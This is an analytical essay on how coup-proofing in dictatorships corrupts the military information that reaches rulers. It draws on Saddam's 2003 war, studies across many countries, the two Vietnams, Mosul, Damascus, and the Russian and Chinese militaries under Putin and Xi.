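Saddam doubted that he would need the plan. He thought that France and Russia would block a war, and Iraq's ambassador in Moscow had sent him a message supporting this view. If the Americans did come, he expected an air campaign and, at worst, an occupation of the south. He held these views despite warnings. Intelligence officers in Iraqi embassies reported the troops gathering in the region, and Tariq Aziz, his veteran foreign policy adviser, persuaded him to cut part of a speech that said America would not attack. Saddam still returned to that claim in public a month before the war.

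Many of his generals also misjudged the 2003 invasion. The air force commander expected a repeat of the 1991 Gulf War, and the director of the Republican Guard staff thought that the invaders would stop in the south. The defence minister later claimed that professional soldiers had not been surprised, but if that is true, few of them seem to have warned Saddam.

Saddam's measures against revolt affected who reported to him once the invasion began on 20 March 2003. In 1998 he had divided the country into four regions and put each under a trusted relative or party figure, who controlled the troops there and answered directly to him. Reports of the fighting along the Euphrates therefore reached Baghdad mainly from politicians. The defence minister said he became little more than Qusay's assistant, collecting information and passing it on. Reports from those weeks survive in captured files, and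 later research shows how accurate they were.

| Date | Report to Baghdad | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Military intelligence logs attacks on at least 34 observation posts, many near Jordan | True; American special forces were raiding the western desert |
| 21 March | The southern command says that the 11th Division has destroyed six tanks near Nasiriyah | Most of the division had dissolved |
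| 24 March | Russian sources say that an American division is on its way through Jordan | False; the main attack came from Kuwait |
| 27 March | A defence ministry committee says that the Americans are avoiding cities and seizing road junctions | True, but the committee also thought that helicopters were landing heavy tanks |
| 28 March | The central Euphrates command says that militia have driven the Americans back near Diwaniyah | The Americans had smashed the militia and later turned towards Kut |
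| 2 April | The Russian ambassador says that the largest force is near Karbala and will not attack Baghdad until about 15 April | The first part was true; American troops were in Baghdad by 7 April |

The reports from the southern command and the central Euphrates are what coup-proofing should produce, since officials told their superiors what they wanted to hear and made the south look secure. But Saddam's most damaging belief in the final days, that the real attack would come from Jordan, rested largely on accurate reports that posts in the west had fallen and on information from the Russians, who had no reason to fear him. An honest staff could have made the same mistake, though a good one would have compared the western reports with what Hamdani was seeing in the south.

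Hamdani's patrols had found a large American supply base in the desert west of Najaf, which convinced him that the main force would come through the gap beside Karbala, southwest of Baghdad. On 2 April he met Qusay and the senior generals. The defence minister brought an order in which Saddam called the southern advance a trick and told the army to prepare for an attack from the west. Hamdani explained why he disagreed, and Qusay hesitated and asked the others. The minister could not say whether Hamdani was right but favoured obeying, and the army's chief of staff said that everyone must be "100 percent with Saddam". Qusay sent the Al-Nida division to the wrong side of Baghdad and ordered a withdrawal from Karbala. Soon afterwards an officer telephoned to report American armour approaching the Qa'id bridge over the Euphrates, and the other generals did not believe him.

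This account comes from Hamdani and flatters him, but the Russian message of the same day matches what he said about Karbala, and the Americans did cross there. Qusay heard the truth from a general who had evidence for it, but gave more weight to his father's order.

Hamdani had asked on 23 March for permission to destroy the bridge, and Saddam had refused, probably because he wanted the bridges for moving troops against a revolt. Hamdani had it wired anyway and gave a colonel a written order to blow it up when the Americans came near. His own chief of staff then told the colonel to ignore the order, because security men would kill Hamdani if the bridge fell. The demolition came late and damaged only one of the bridge's two spans. That night the Republican Guard's chief of staff still believed that the bridge was gone, and said that helicopters had delivered the American tanks on the near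 bank, as the committee of 27 March had supposed.

Hamdani, the most candid officer in this account, also withheld information from his superiors. Saddam had forbidden the Republican Guard to deploy west of the Euphrates, and when the chief of staff cancelled Hamdani's order to cross, Hamdani did not tell him that two battalions were already there. Hamdani was right about Karbala, but his silence gave headquarters a false picture of its own forces. Rigid control gives able officers a reason to hide their own actions as well as bad news.

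### Whether fear produced the false reports

The false battle reports appear in captured files, so they were not invented later in custody. The reasons for the false reporting are less certain. Soldiers of every regime overcount enemy losses, and American forces often went around towns and pulled back, which let local officials believe they had won.

The best documentary evidence of fear is a set of rules from January 1998 for the Fedayeen Saddam, a militia Saddam had created to crush uprisings. A section commander faced execution if his section lost a fight, a platoon commander if two of his sections lost, and so on up to the commander of an area. Any fighter who hid information about state security also faced execution. The rules punished the defeat itself, but a commander who reported one incriminated himself, so he had little more to lose by lying. In March 2003 the Fedayeen sent Baghdad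 some of the wildest claims, including 42 tanks destroyed near Karbala.

Bad news about equipment reached Saddam more easily than bad news about battles. In 1995 the air force assured him that it was improving. He evidently did not believe this, because two months before the invasion, according to the air force's commander, he judged its aircraft too few and too poor to fight. He ordered his men to hide them, and the air force did not fly a single sortie.

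Some of Saddam's ignorance in the last weeks of his rule came from hiding from American bombs. He moved between safe houses, and guards took anything battery-powered from ministers before driving them to him in cars with black curtains. Air attacks also cut the army's communications. A ruler who did not fear a coup would also have lost touch with the front, although he would have had better officers to leave in charge.

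False reports seem to have affected Saddam's diplomacy most directly. In the first ten days of the 2003 war, Iraq asked Russia, France and China not to support ceasefire proposals, because a ceasefire would legitimize the coalition's presence. On 30 March Saddam's secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell Paris and Moscow that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. At the time, American tanks were a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refuelling for the final advance. Saddam opposed a ceasefire because he thought he did not need one, though Washington would probably have rejected it anyway.

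## Tests of the pattern across countries and wars

Iraq's files cover only one ruler, who was unusually violent. To see whether coup-proofing does similar harm elsewhere, political scientists have compared casualties and outcomes across many wars, as well as the armies of two rival dictatorships, and have simulated coups in laboratory experiments. They mostly agree that coup-proofed armies fight worse. Most of them measured how armies fought rather than what their rulers were told, so the claim that coup-proofing corrupts rulers' information still rests mainly on case histories such as Iraq's and Egypt's.

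### Casualties and defeats

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, paired attackers with defenders and compared the dead on each side. According to Sudduth's summary, the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its own soldiers died for each enemy soldier they killed. Their index of coup-proofing is the number of ground forces able to fight a coup, weighted by size. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the troops. A state with a single army scores 1, a state with a fifth of its troops in a guard force and the rest in the army scores about 1.5, and a state with two forces of equal size scores 2.

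The index measures only counterbalancing, so an undivided army would score 1 whether its officers spoke freely or were afraid to report a broken tank.

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, looked more broadly at victory and defeat. They asked thirteen questions about each state that had fought another over roughly the past century, such as whether an intelligence service watched the army and whether the army had put down dissent at home in the previous five years. Earlier researchers had often used recent coups as the sign of trouble between ruler and army. By that measure the United States and Iraq were alike when they fought in 1991, since neither had had a recent coup, but Iraq had avoided coups only because Saddam had purged anyone able to carry one out. Narang and Talmadge found that states that coup-proofed, or that gave their armies a large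 role at home, were substantially less likely to win, even after allowing for wealth, weapons and type of regime.

Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose as armies that did not. Every army that excluded officers this way lost within six months, a result so uniform that there were probably few of them. Armies heavily involved in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of other armies. Neither ideological training nor the presence of paramilitary forces made a significant difference.

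The finding about paramilitaries seems to conflict with the result from Pilster and Böhmelt, whose index counts such forces. Both results may be right, because a state can lose more men than its enemy and still win. Dividing the forces may also do less harm than choosing officers badly. If so, studies that measure coup-proofing only by the number of rival forces cover one of its milder forms.

### North and South Vietnam

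Statistics on whole countries cannot easily separate the effects of an army's practices from those of the state's poverty, politics and enemies. Talmadge tries to avoid this problem by comparing North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both were poor, mostly rural dictatorships that had emerged from French rule, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies.

South Vietnam's rulers had good reason to fear a coup. In 1954 the army's chief of staff boasted that he could start one by picking up the telephone. Officers tried to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1960, two pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and a coup removed him in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who came to power in 1965, had taken part in coup plots himself. North Vietnam had no history of coups, and many of its senior commanders were also leaders of the Communist Party.

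| Area | South Vietnam | North Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Loyalty came first, and Diem and Thieu moved able officers aside | Party membership helped a career, but officers also needed proven military skill |
| Training | In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of combat battalions did none | Realistic practice in small and large units; military subjects gained time at the expense of political ones |
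| Command | The palace gave orders directly to divisions; airborne troops, marines and rangers had separate chains | The commander decided in battle, and the political officer deferred to him |
| Information | Informers sat on commanders' staffs, and Thieu banned even informal contact between officers | Units worked with their neighbours and met to criticize their own performance |

South Vietnam's 1st Division broke the pattern. It was stationed near the northern border, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and from 1964 it faced an influx of some 50,000 enemy fighters. Thieu gave command to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled officer with no interest in politics, who chose his battalion commanders by their records and trained them hard. Talmadge cites the division against the view that nationalism explains the North's strength, since its men were no more nationalist than other southern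 soldiers. But Truong had also just crushed a protest movement on the government's behalf. Thieu may have let him build a good division more because he already trusted him than because it was far from Saigon.

The comparison is the best evidence that fear of coups shapes an army's practices, but it is weaker evidence about the information that reaches rulers. Much of the evidence that officers in the North reported candidly comes from captured papers and the army's official history, which would probably say little about officers punished for bad news. The evidence on the South comes largely from American advisers and from generals who had lost the war and had reason to blame Thieu. Even taken at face value, it shows that officers could not talk to each other, but not what Diem or Thieu believed about the army. Diem's direct line to his division commanders may even have brought him news faster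 than a normal chain of command would have.

### Civil wars

Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, asks whether coup-proofing makes rebellion more likely. He follows 107 countries under authoritarian rule from 1971 to 2011 and records each new conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, leaving out those that were coups. He measures coup-proofing with Pilster and Böhmelt's index, and estimates the risk of a coup each year from factors such as national wealth, economic growth, the size of the army and the time since the last attempt.

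In a country with an index of 3, the chance that a conflict would begin in a given year was 1.5 percent with no risk of a coup, 2.7 percent when the chance of a coup attempt was 10 percent, and 5.8 percent when it was 20 percent. Powell's explanation is that coup-proofed regimes often have excellent troops in the units that guard the ruler, but rebels know that a ruler who fears a coup will not send those troops out to fight them.

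Powell's results link a higher risk of a coup to more conflict only in countries that have divided their forces a great deal. His coefficients imply that at the median index of 1.6, raising the risk from zero to 10 percent is associated with odds of conflict about a third lower, and the association turns positive only above an index of roughly 2.2. He also uses one-tailed tests, a lenient standard. Poverty and slow growth can both raise his estimate of coup risk and cause rebellions, though he controls for wealth.

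If his explanation is right, a coup-proofed state can fight badly even when its ruler has accurate information. That makes it even harder to infer from a defeat that the ruler was receiving false reports.

### Coups in the laboratory

In *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, Bausch (2018) tests two models on volunteers. In the first, a leader chooses between an able general and a less able but more loyal one. In the second, a general becomes more skilled with each war he fights, and therefore more dangerous to the leader, who then has a reason to rotate commanders.

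The volunteers played in groups that fought a war in every round, and victory benefited everyone in the group equally. In some groups the general could overthrow the leader in a coup, some groups held elections, and in others the leader never changed. Leaders who faced coups were more likely than other leaders to choose the loyal general and to rotate generals. Bausch thinks the constant warfare made this result harder to get, because a weak general put his leaders at a disadvantage in every round.

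Because Bausch set the conditions of his experiment himself, the threat of a coup must have caused the difference in behaviour. It did so even though the leaders saw how good each general was and everyone agreed about the enemy. This counts against McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which an able general is dangerous only when he and the ruler disagree about the outside threat.

The game favours loyalists in one respect, because a leader never lost office by losing a war. This matches the case in the commander example where d is zero and the loyal commander is always safer. It is also unclear whether rotation protected leaders. Bausch found little connection between a general's chance of success and whether he attempted a coup, so leaders who feared experienced generals may have misjudged who was likely to attempt one.

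### Measuring what a ruler hears

These results could all occur without anyone deceiving a ruler. On this point, Narang and Talmadge ask only whether civilian leaders and officers have a regular forum for exchanging information. Jost's data on how leaders organize their advisers come closer to measuring deception, but he too records the channels and not what passed through them, and a ruler who meets his generals regularly may still hear only good news.

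Researchers could measure distortion directly wherever an archive holds two records of the same fact. If a brigade's mechanics log 60 of its 100 tanks as running, but the brigade reports 75 to headquarters, it has exaggerated by 15 percentage points. With such records from many brigades, researchers could test whether the exaggeration grows at each headquarters on the way to the ruler, and whether it is larger under rulers who punish bad news more harshly.

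A purge would allow a sharper test. If the exaggeration rose from 15 points to 30 in the divisions that lost officers, but only from 15 to 18 in the others, the purge would account for about 12 points of the increase. The comparison fails if the ruler purged the divisions that already lied most, so the best cases would be arrests unrelated to performance, such as arrests of officers from one clan or province.

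To test whether armies whose rulers fear coups exaggerate enemy losses more than other armies do, researchers need to compare battle reports with the enemy's own lists of its losses. To check what headquarters told the ruler, they need minutes or recordings of his meetings, which few regimes leave behind.

A version of Bausch's game could test the pattern more cheaply in a laboratory. Only the general would know the group's chance of winning, and he would report it to a leader who could dismiss him and then choose whether to fight. The experimenter could vary the cost of dismissal and measure how far the reports departed from the truth. Because volunteers would risk only a few dollars, while Saddam's officers risked their lives, the size of the effect would mean little, but its direction would be informative.

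### Whether weak armies invite coup-proofing

A more basic problem with the statistical studies is that coup-proofing and defeat would go together even if coup-proofing did no harm. An army that is badly paid, badly led and humiliated in its last war is likely to lose again and also to plot, and a ruler who sees the plotting will divide it.

Recent work on when rulers divide their forces makes this worry more serious. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), by Artem Kyzym, compares dictatorships before and after coup attempts and finds that rulers divide their forces more after a failed attempt, though the effect is moderate. By then the army has just fought itself and has probably lost some of its ablest officers to prison. Sudduth, in *Replication Data for*, a study of coup risk and leader survival, proposes that rulers become less likely to start coup-proofing as the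 danger of a coup rises. This makes sense if coup-proofing itself provokes officers, as De Bruin's finding about new rival forces suggests. A cautious ruler would then wait until his officers were too weak to respond, and a researcher who measured the army afterwards would wrongly blame its weakness on the division.

War also affects coup-proofing. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states, which may be one reason Saddam could loosen his controls after six years of fighting Iran. A researcher who codes a country's coup-proofing only once, at the start of a war, will miss such changes.

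These objections most weaken the comparisons of casualties and defeats. They apply less to Iraq's recovery between 1986 and 1988, when the same army improved within two years, or to the 1st Division, which belonged to the same army as the units that did not train, and they do not apply to the experiment.

### Control without harm

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some measures secure a ruler's control without weakening his army. Some of the evidence above supports him. Narang and Talmadge found no significant harm from ideological training, and North Vietnam's army fought extremely well with political officers even in its small units.

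Such measures may still distort reports. Expulsion from the party ended a North Vietnamese officer's career, so he too had reason not to displease his superiors. Reiter's objection weakens the claim that control always reduces fighting power. Whether it also weakens the case for a loyalty-information tradeoff depends on what officers in such armies report, and nobody has compared that across countries.

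Not every dictator faces a high risk of a coup. Talmadge expects strong single-party states to be about as safe from coups as stable democracies, and she points to China's military successes in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962. Weak democracies can be at greater risk, and soldiers have overthrown elected governments in Turkey, Pakistan and Thailand. But a ruler who is safe from a military coup may still get bad information if he fears his civilian officials, as Mao did by 1969.

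### The price from the ruler's side

Even a ruler who accepts that coup-proofing weakens his army may choose it. Powell cites a count in which coups have removed over five times as many leaders as rebellions, the next most common irregular means of removal. According to Sudduth, recent research suggests that a coup-proofed ruler may face few consequences at home for defeat abroad, since nobody is left who can punish him.

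Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that rulers who have weakened their armies to prevent coups compensate with alliances and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The alliance may instead come first, since an ally's protection makes a weak army less risky for the ruler. Talmadge thinks the American alliance had this effect in South Vietnam, where poor fighting tended to bring more American help.

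In July 2014, weeks after Mosul fell, Erica De Bruin applied this reasoning to Iraq's elected prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki. According to Hamilton College's summary of her article, she argued that dividing and politicizing his forces was rational because a coup is far more serious for a leader than a defeat.

This defence assumes that the ruler knows roughly how much military strength he is giving up. A ruler who believes that coup-proofing has weakened his army by a tenth, when it has weakened it by half, has not made a rational bargain. If coup-proofing also corrupts his information, it keeps him from seeing how much weaker his army has become.

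### Mosul, 2014

Maliki began taking direct control of the armed forces in 2007. He expanded a special operations force from about 4,500 men to 10,000 and made it answer to him. In late 2010 he replaced dozens of experienced intelligence officers with loyalists from his party, and an American general complained that new commanders in the north did not know Mosul. In June 2014 Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the city. Powell cites reports that two army divisions, up to 30,000 men, fled from about 800 fighters.

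The figure of 30,000 is probably too high. That November Maliki's successor, Haider al-Abadi, told parliament that an investigation had found 50,000 soldiers in four divisions who existed only on paper. Officers kept the pay of these "ghost soldiers" or shared it with men who stayed at home. The army's records therefore overstated even its size.

The officers reported false troop numbers on a large scale for money, not out of fear of the ruler. Coup-proofing may have helped them, because a commander who owes his post to loyalty has less to fear from an inspector, and a ruler may tolerate theft as a form of payment. But armies whose leaders fear no coup have also padded their rolls. It is also unclear whether Maliki was deceived or did not ask, since a headcount by his own special forces would have exposed the fraud within a week.

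Outsiders misjudged the army as well. The United States had spent billions of dollars on it, and in January 2014 Barack Obama compared Islamic State to a junior varsity team. Powell notes that every standard numerical measure of military strength would have supported the comparison.

Maliki still had one capable force. In August, after the army in the north had collapsed, he deployed these elite troops around Baghdad while rivals pressed him to resign. Within days he gave up his bid to stay in office, and he left in September.

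### Damascus, 2024

In 2000 Bashar al-Asad inherited the system of guards and rival security services that his father, Hafez, had built to prevent coups. It worked, in that no officers overthrew either ruler during the family's 54 years in power. But at the end of November 2024 rebels took Aleppo, and the army gave way city by city. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Asad flew to Moscow.

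Little is known about what Asad heard in his last days in power. His last prime minister, Mohammed al-Jalali, said afterwards that he telephoned Asad late on 7 December and described the panic in the streets and the flight of people from Homs towards the coast. Asad replied that they would see tomorrow. If Jalali's account is true, at least one official gave Asad bad news plainly, though only hours before his government fell. A commander told Reuters that on the same day Asad assured a meeting of military and security chiefs that Russian help was coming, in which case the ruler was misleading his officers.

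Both accounts come from men with reasons to distance themselves from Asad, and neither addresses the earlier question of whether he knew how far his army had decayed. He may have known and relied on Russia and Iran to compensate for its weakness, as they had for much of the civil war. Historians would need readiness reports from the years before 2024, and some record of which ones reached him, to settle the question.

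## Russia and China under Putin and Xi

Historians can listen to recordings of Saddam's meetings but not of Vladimir Putin's or Xi Jinping's, so the evidence about these two rulers has to come from public events. Russia has fought a large war in Ukraine since February 2022, and some of its officers' false reports have come to light because Ukraine could disprove them. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, but since 2023 Xi has removed so many generals that foreign researchers keep databases of them. The evidence from Russia is mostly about officers' reports, while the evidence from China mostly shows how a ruler treats his officers.

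### Putin's controls over the army

Putin's system has much in common with the ones Quinlivan described in the Middle East. Officers of the FSB, the domestic security service that Putin once headed, work inside army units and report to the FSB instead of the unit's commander. In 2016 Putin turned the interior ministry's troops and riot police into a National Guard that answers directly to him, led by his former chief bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov. Until 2023 he let the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin run Wagner, a private army that the state paid for.

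These arrangements do not prove that Putin feared a coup, since the National Guard spends much of its time policing protests and Wagner let Russia fight in Africa and Syria without admitting it. But a Russian ruler has a precedent to worry about. In August 1991, the heads of the KGB, the army and the interior ministry tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev.

Bharadvaj and Woods (2022), in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them*, argue that Russia's army had the faults Talmadge describes in promotion, training, command and information, and that these contributed to a badly planned war. Woods led the study of Saddam's captured files, and nearly all the article's evidence concerns Iraq's 1980 invasion of Iran. Writing three months into Russia's war, they draw a parallel with Iraq but offer little about what any Russian officer had reported.

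Many Russian soldiers captured in the first days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine said they had expected an exercise. Some Iraqi airmen had also thought they were preparing for an exercise until hours before Iraq's attack, so their aircraft carried the wrong munitions and fuel. A ruler who hides his plan from the officers who will carry it out cannot learn from them whether it will work. But he may hide it to surprise the enemy, even if he does not fear his officers.

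### What Putin heard in 2022

Three days before the invasion, Russian television showed Putin asking his Security Council one by one whether to recognize two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, and Putin kept telling him to speak plainly until he gave a clear yes. The scene shows that a senior official was nervous about departing from the expected answer in public, but not what he or anyone else had told Putin in private.

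Putin's staff may not have warned him that a war in Ukraine would be difficult, but accurate warnings were publicly available. In early February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the General Staff, published an article in a Moscow military weekly predicting that Ukrainians would fight and that the war would not be easy.

Several accounts blame the FSB department responsible for Ukraine for assuring Putin that Ukraine would collapse. In March 2022 the Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan reported that the department's chief, Sergei Beseda, was under house arrest. Three years later Beseda was one of Russia's two lead negotiators at talks with the Americans in Riyadh. Either the report was wrong or Putin forgave Beseda, so the case is poor evidence of how Putin treats people who misinform him.

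On 30 March 2022 the White House said that Putin felt misled by the military, and that his advisers were misinforming him about the army's performance and the economy because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. Asked about this the next day, President Joe Biden said that "we don't have that much hard evidence." Washington also had an interest in making Putin and his generals distrust each other. But American intelligence had correctly predicted the invasion, so it evidently had good sources in Moscow.

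American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, though none of them had reason to fear Putin. Much of the optimism in Moscow may therefore have been an ordinary misjudgement of Ukraine's army and government. Egorov and Sonin attribute the invasion to the poor advisers of a "degenerate autocracy", but that explanation needs evidence that Putin's advisers judged worse than well-informed outsiders.

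The best test case from those weeks is Putin's public promise on 8 March that no conscripts were fighting in Ukraine. The next day the defence ministry admitted that some were and that Ukraine had captured several. An American official later said that Putin had not known, but he may have known and lied, since the promise was meant for soldiers' mothers.

### Prigozhin and Popov

In theory, a rival like Prigozhin exposes an army's lies to the ruler. He had his own troops at the front, his own access to Putin and a large audience online. For months in 2023 he accused the defence ministry of withholding shells and hiding losses, and on 23 June he said that it had deceived the public and the president about the reasons for the war. He was not a neutral witness, since the ministry had ordered fighters like his to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independence.

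That night Prigozhin's men seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. He turned the column back about 200 kilometres from the capital after Belarus's president brokered a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, not Putin, so the mutiny is a borderline coup. Like Rifaat al-Asad's Defense Companies in 1984, Wagner was a parallel force that itself became a threat. The National Guard did not stop the column, and Zolotov announced days later that the Guard would receive heavy weapons.

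The Wagner mutiny of June 2023 probably made officers' complaints look more dangerous. Less than three weeks later, Major General Ivan Popov, who commanded an army on the southern front, said in a leaked recording that his superiors had dismissed him for telling them the truth. He had complained that his troops lacked the means to find and hit the Ukrainian artillery that was killing and wounding many of them. In May 2024 the authorities arrested him on a charge of fraud involving metal meant for fortifications. He denied the charge, but a military court sentenced him to five years in prison in April 2025.

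Popov may have been guilty, since theft from fortification budgets was common. Either way, other officers saw a general complain, lose his command and go to prison.

Gerasimov had the most to lose from Popov's complaint, which criticized his conduct of the war. A chief of staff who silences a critic to protect his own position is behaving as careerists do in many armies. But Putin had kept Gerasimov in his post despite the failures of 2022. Gerasimov's loyalty during the mutiny was one good reason to keep him, so a fear of coups may have affected what Putin heard.

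### Towns captured on paper

Russian war bloggers, most of whom support the war, say a commander has taken a village "on credit" when he reports its capture before his troops arrive, because he then has to send men to make the report true. In November 2024 they accused commanders near Siversk, in eastern Ukraine, of doing this. The general in charge of that part of the front lost his post soon afterwards, though officials described the change as routine.

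On 20 November 2025 Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told Putin on camera at a command post that Russian troops had captured the city of Kupiansk. Ukraine denied it. On 12 December President Volodymyr Zelensky published a video of himself at the entrance to the city, and Ukrainian troops retook much of it. Putin made light of the video at his annual press conference a week later. Gerasimov's report was false or at least premature, but this does not prove that he deceived Putin, who could watch Zelensky's video himself and may have wanted a victory to announce during peace talks.

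Officers also exaggerate in armies whose leaders do not fear a coup. American commanders in Vietnam inflated the number of enemy dead because their superiors judged them by that count. Blaming coup-proofing for the false report from Kupiansk would require evidence that Putin's precautions made lying easier or safer. The FSB officers inside the units should have made lying harder, unless they were repeating the commanders' reports. There is good evidence of both precautions against disloyalty and false reports in Russia, but nobody has documented that the precautions caused the false reports.

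### The purge in China

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Six officers served under him when the current commission took office in 2022.

| Officer | Post | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; expelled from the party and the military in September |
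| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Last seen in public in March 2025; expelled that October |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Lost his post in 2023; expelled from the party in 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | The same as Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Now vice chairman |

Xinhua's official announcement, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), mentions only "serious discipline and law violations". In late October the party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, its top decision-making body. Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) cites one analyst's calculation that 74 percent of members attended the meeting that promoted him, the lowest rate since Mao's time. Five of the commission's seven seats were empty in September,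 and a scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) did not expect Xi to fill them before the party congress in late 2027.

The purge extends far below the commission. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) compiled a database of generals and lieutenant generals for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They found that between 2022 and February 2026 the authorities had officially purged 36 of these officers, and 65 more were missing or probably purged. These include 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later. Xi had promoted most of them. By contrast, McMahon and Slantchev calculate that Saddam kept at least three-quarters of his wartime high command.

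The larger figures include officers whom Lin and colleagues count as potentially purged because they missed important meetings they should have attended. At least one of them, the commander of the Central Theatre Command, reappeared before Xi replaced him. The count also includes eleven officers who had already retired. But the confirmed cases alone include five of the six officers on the commission and all four former commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles.

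In February, only 11 of 52 key posts had a confirmed holder, and acting officers filled another 23. Xi has since promoted new generals, but acting or unconfirmed officers still held many senior posts in August, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

### Rules against false readiness

The PLA openly acknowledges that its units misreport their readiness. In March 2024 General He Weidong demanded a crackdown on "fake combat capabilities". Analysts quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese general calls for crackdown on 'fake combat capabilities' in the military* thought he might mean flawed equipment, deception during training, or both. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) cites disciplinary regulations from February 2025 that penalize officers who manipulate training results to improve their reputations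 or avoid punishment. It also cites a November 2025 newspaper article about an army brigade that had been "waiting for alerts on Thursdays". The headline implies the troops knew when their surprise alerts would come.

New party rules for China's military took effect on 1 January 2026. According to The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025), they call for eradicating fake combat capabilities. They also make "erroneous political remarks" an explicit offence, along with failure to uphold the system that gives Xi the final say on military matters.

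The two aims can work against each other. In the earlier example, an officer loses 2 by admitting that his brigade is unready and 10 if inspectors catch him lying, so he lies when he thinks the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. Suppose the new rules raise the penalty for lying to 15, but an honest report can now also count as an erroneous remark, which raises the penalty for honesty to 6. He will then lie whenever he thinks the chance of discovery is below 40 percent, and the tougher rules will have produced more false reports. Whether this has happened depends on how inspectors treat an officer who says that a target set by Xi cannot be met, and Beijing has not published enough of the rules to tell.

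Some of the misreporting has little to do with fear. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 24* (2026) quotes a complaint in the PLA's own press that units leave new subjects out of their daily training because results come slowly and are hard to measure. Any army that grades its units will have some of this problem.

### Why Xi removed his generals

Wuthnow, who works at the US National Defense University, compares explanations of the purge using the careers of 43 officers on a Pentagon list of those removed between 2023 and December 2025. One explanation is a struggle between factions, especially a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua. Wuthnow finds that 18 of the 43 had served with or near He Weidong, but only four had been in the army group from which the clique supposedly came. The figure of 18 is hard to interpret without knowing how many officers who kept their posts had also served with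 or near him.

Wuthnow prefers the explanation that Xi wants the army ready for war by 2027, its centenary, and is removing officers who stand in the way. The timing of the purge fits this explanation. Of the 15 officers purged before a speech Xi gave in June 2024, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the equipment department, where corruption in weapons buying was worst. Of the 25 purged after it, 21 came from elsewhere and 16 were operational commanders, who are responsible for preparing troops to fight. On this reading, the purge is an attempt to correct false information. Wuthnow suggests, without direct evidence, that inspectors could have found He Weidong and his associates concealing or distorting readiness reports.

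Operational commanders are also the officers best able to lead a coup, so their removal is equally consistent with Xi protecting himself against rivals. Wuthnow accepts that this motive may explain the fall of Zhang Youxia, who had known Xi for decades and had become the only vice chairman with command experience. The PLA's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the party's "absolute leadership" over the army, but not of plotting against Xi.

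John Culver offers a different version of the political motive in CSIS's collection *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. In 1989 senior commanders resisted for weeks before troops moved against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Culver thinks Xi wants an army that would obey at once in a similar crisis. In Paine's terms, Xi may be guarding more against soldiers who stand aside during protests than against a coup.

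A third explanation is that the generals told Xi something he did not want to hear. The American political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring, because everyone near the top of the PLA has taken bribes, paid them or tolerated them. He says Xi may have come to distrust his generals because they expressed realistic doubts about the goals for 2027. If so, Zhang's fall resembles that of Nizar al-Khazraji, who told Saddam in 1990 that Iraq would lose to the United States. No document or witness has confirmed Christensen's suggestion.

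If Xi removed He Weidong for faking readiness, the remaining officers have reason to report problems sooner, but if he removed Zhang for doubting the timetable, they have reason to keep such doubts to themselves. Xi may also have removed the two men for different reasons. Officers in Beijing presumably know more than foreigners do, but they too have to guess at the reasons behind vague charges.

### Whether the purge will leave Xi misinformed

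In his essay for the CSIS collection, Wuthnow argues that the disruption will pass. Xi's reorganization of the army in 2015 and 2016 was also disruptive, but the PLA came out of it stronger. The next generals will be better educated and more experienced in modern operations, and Xi may trust them more than the men they replace. Wuthnow worries about the end of the decade, when Xi may believe he finally has a clean and capable army. Newly promoted generals might then be too weak to push back if he became as optimistic about Taiwan as Putin was about Ukraine.

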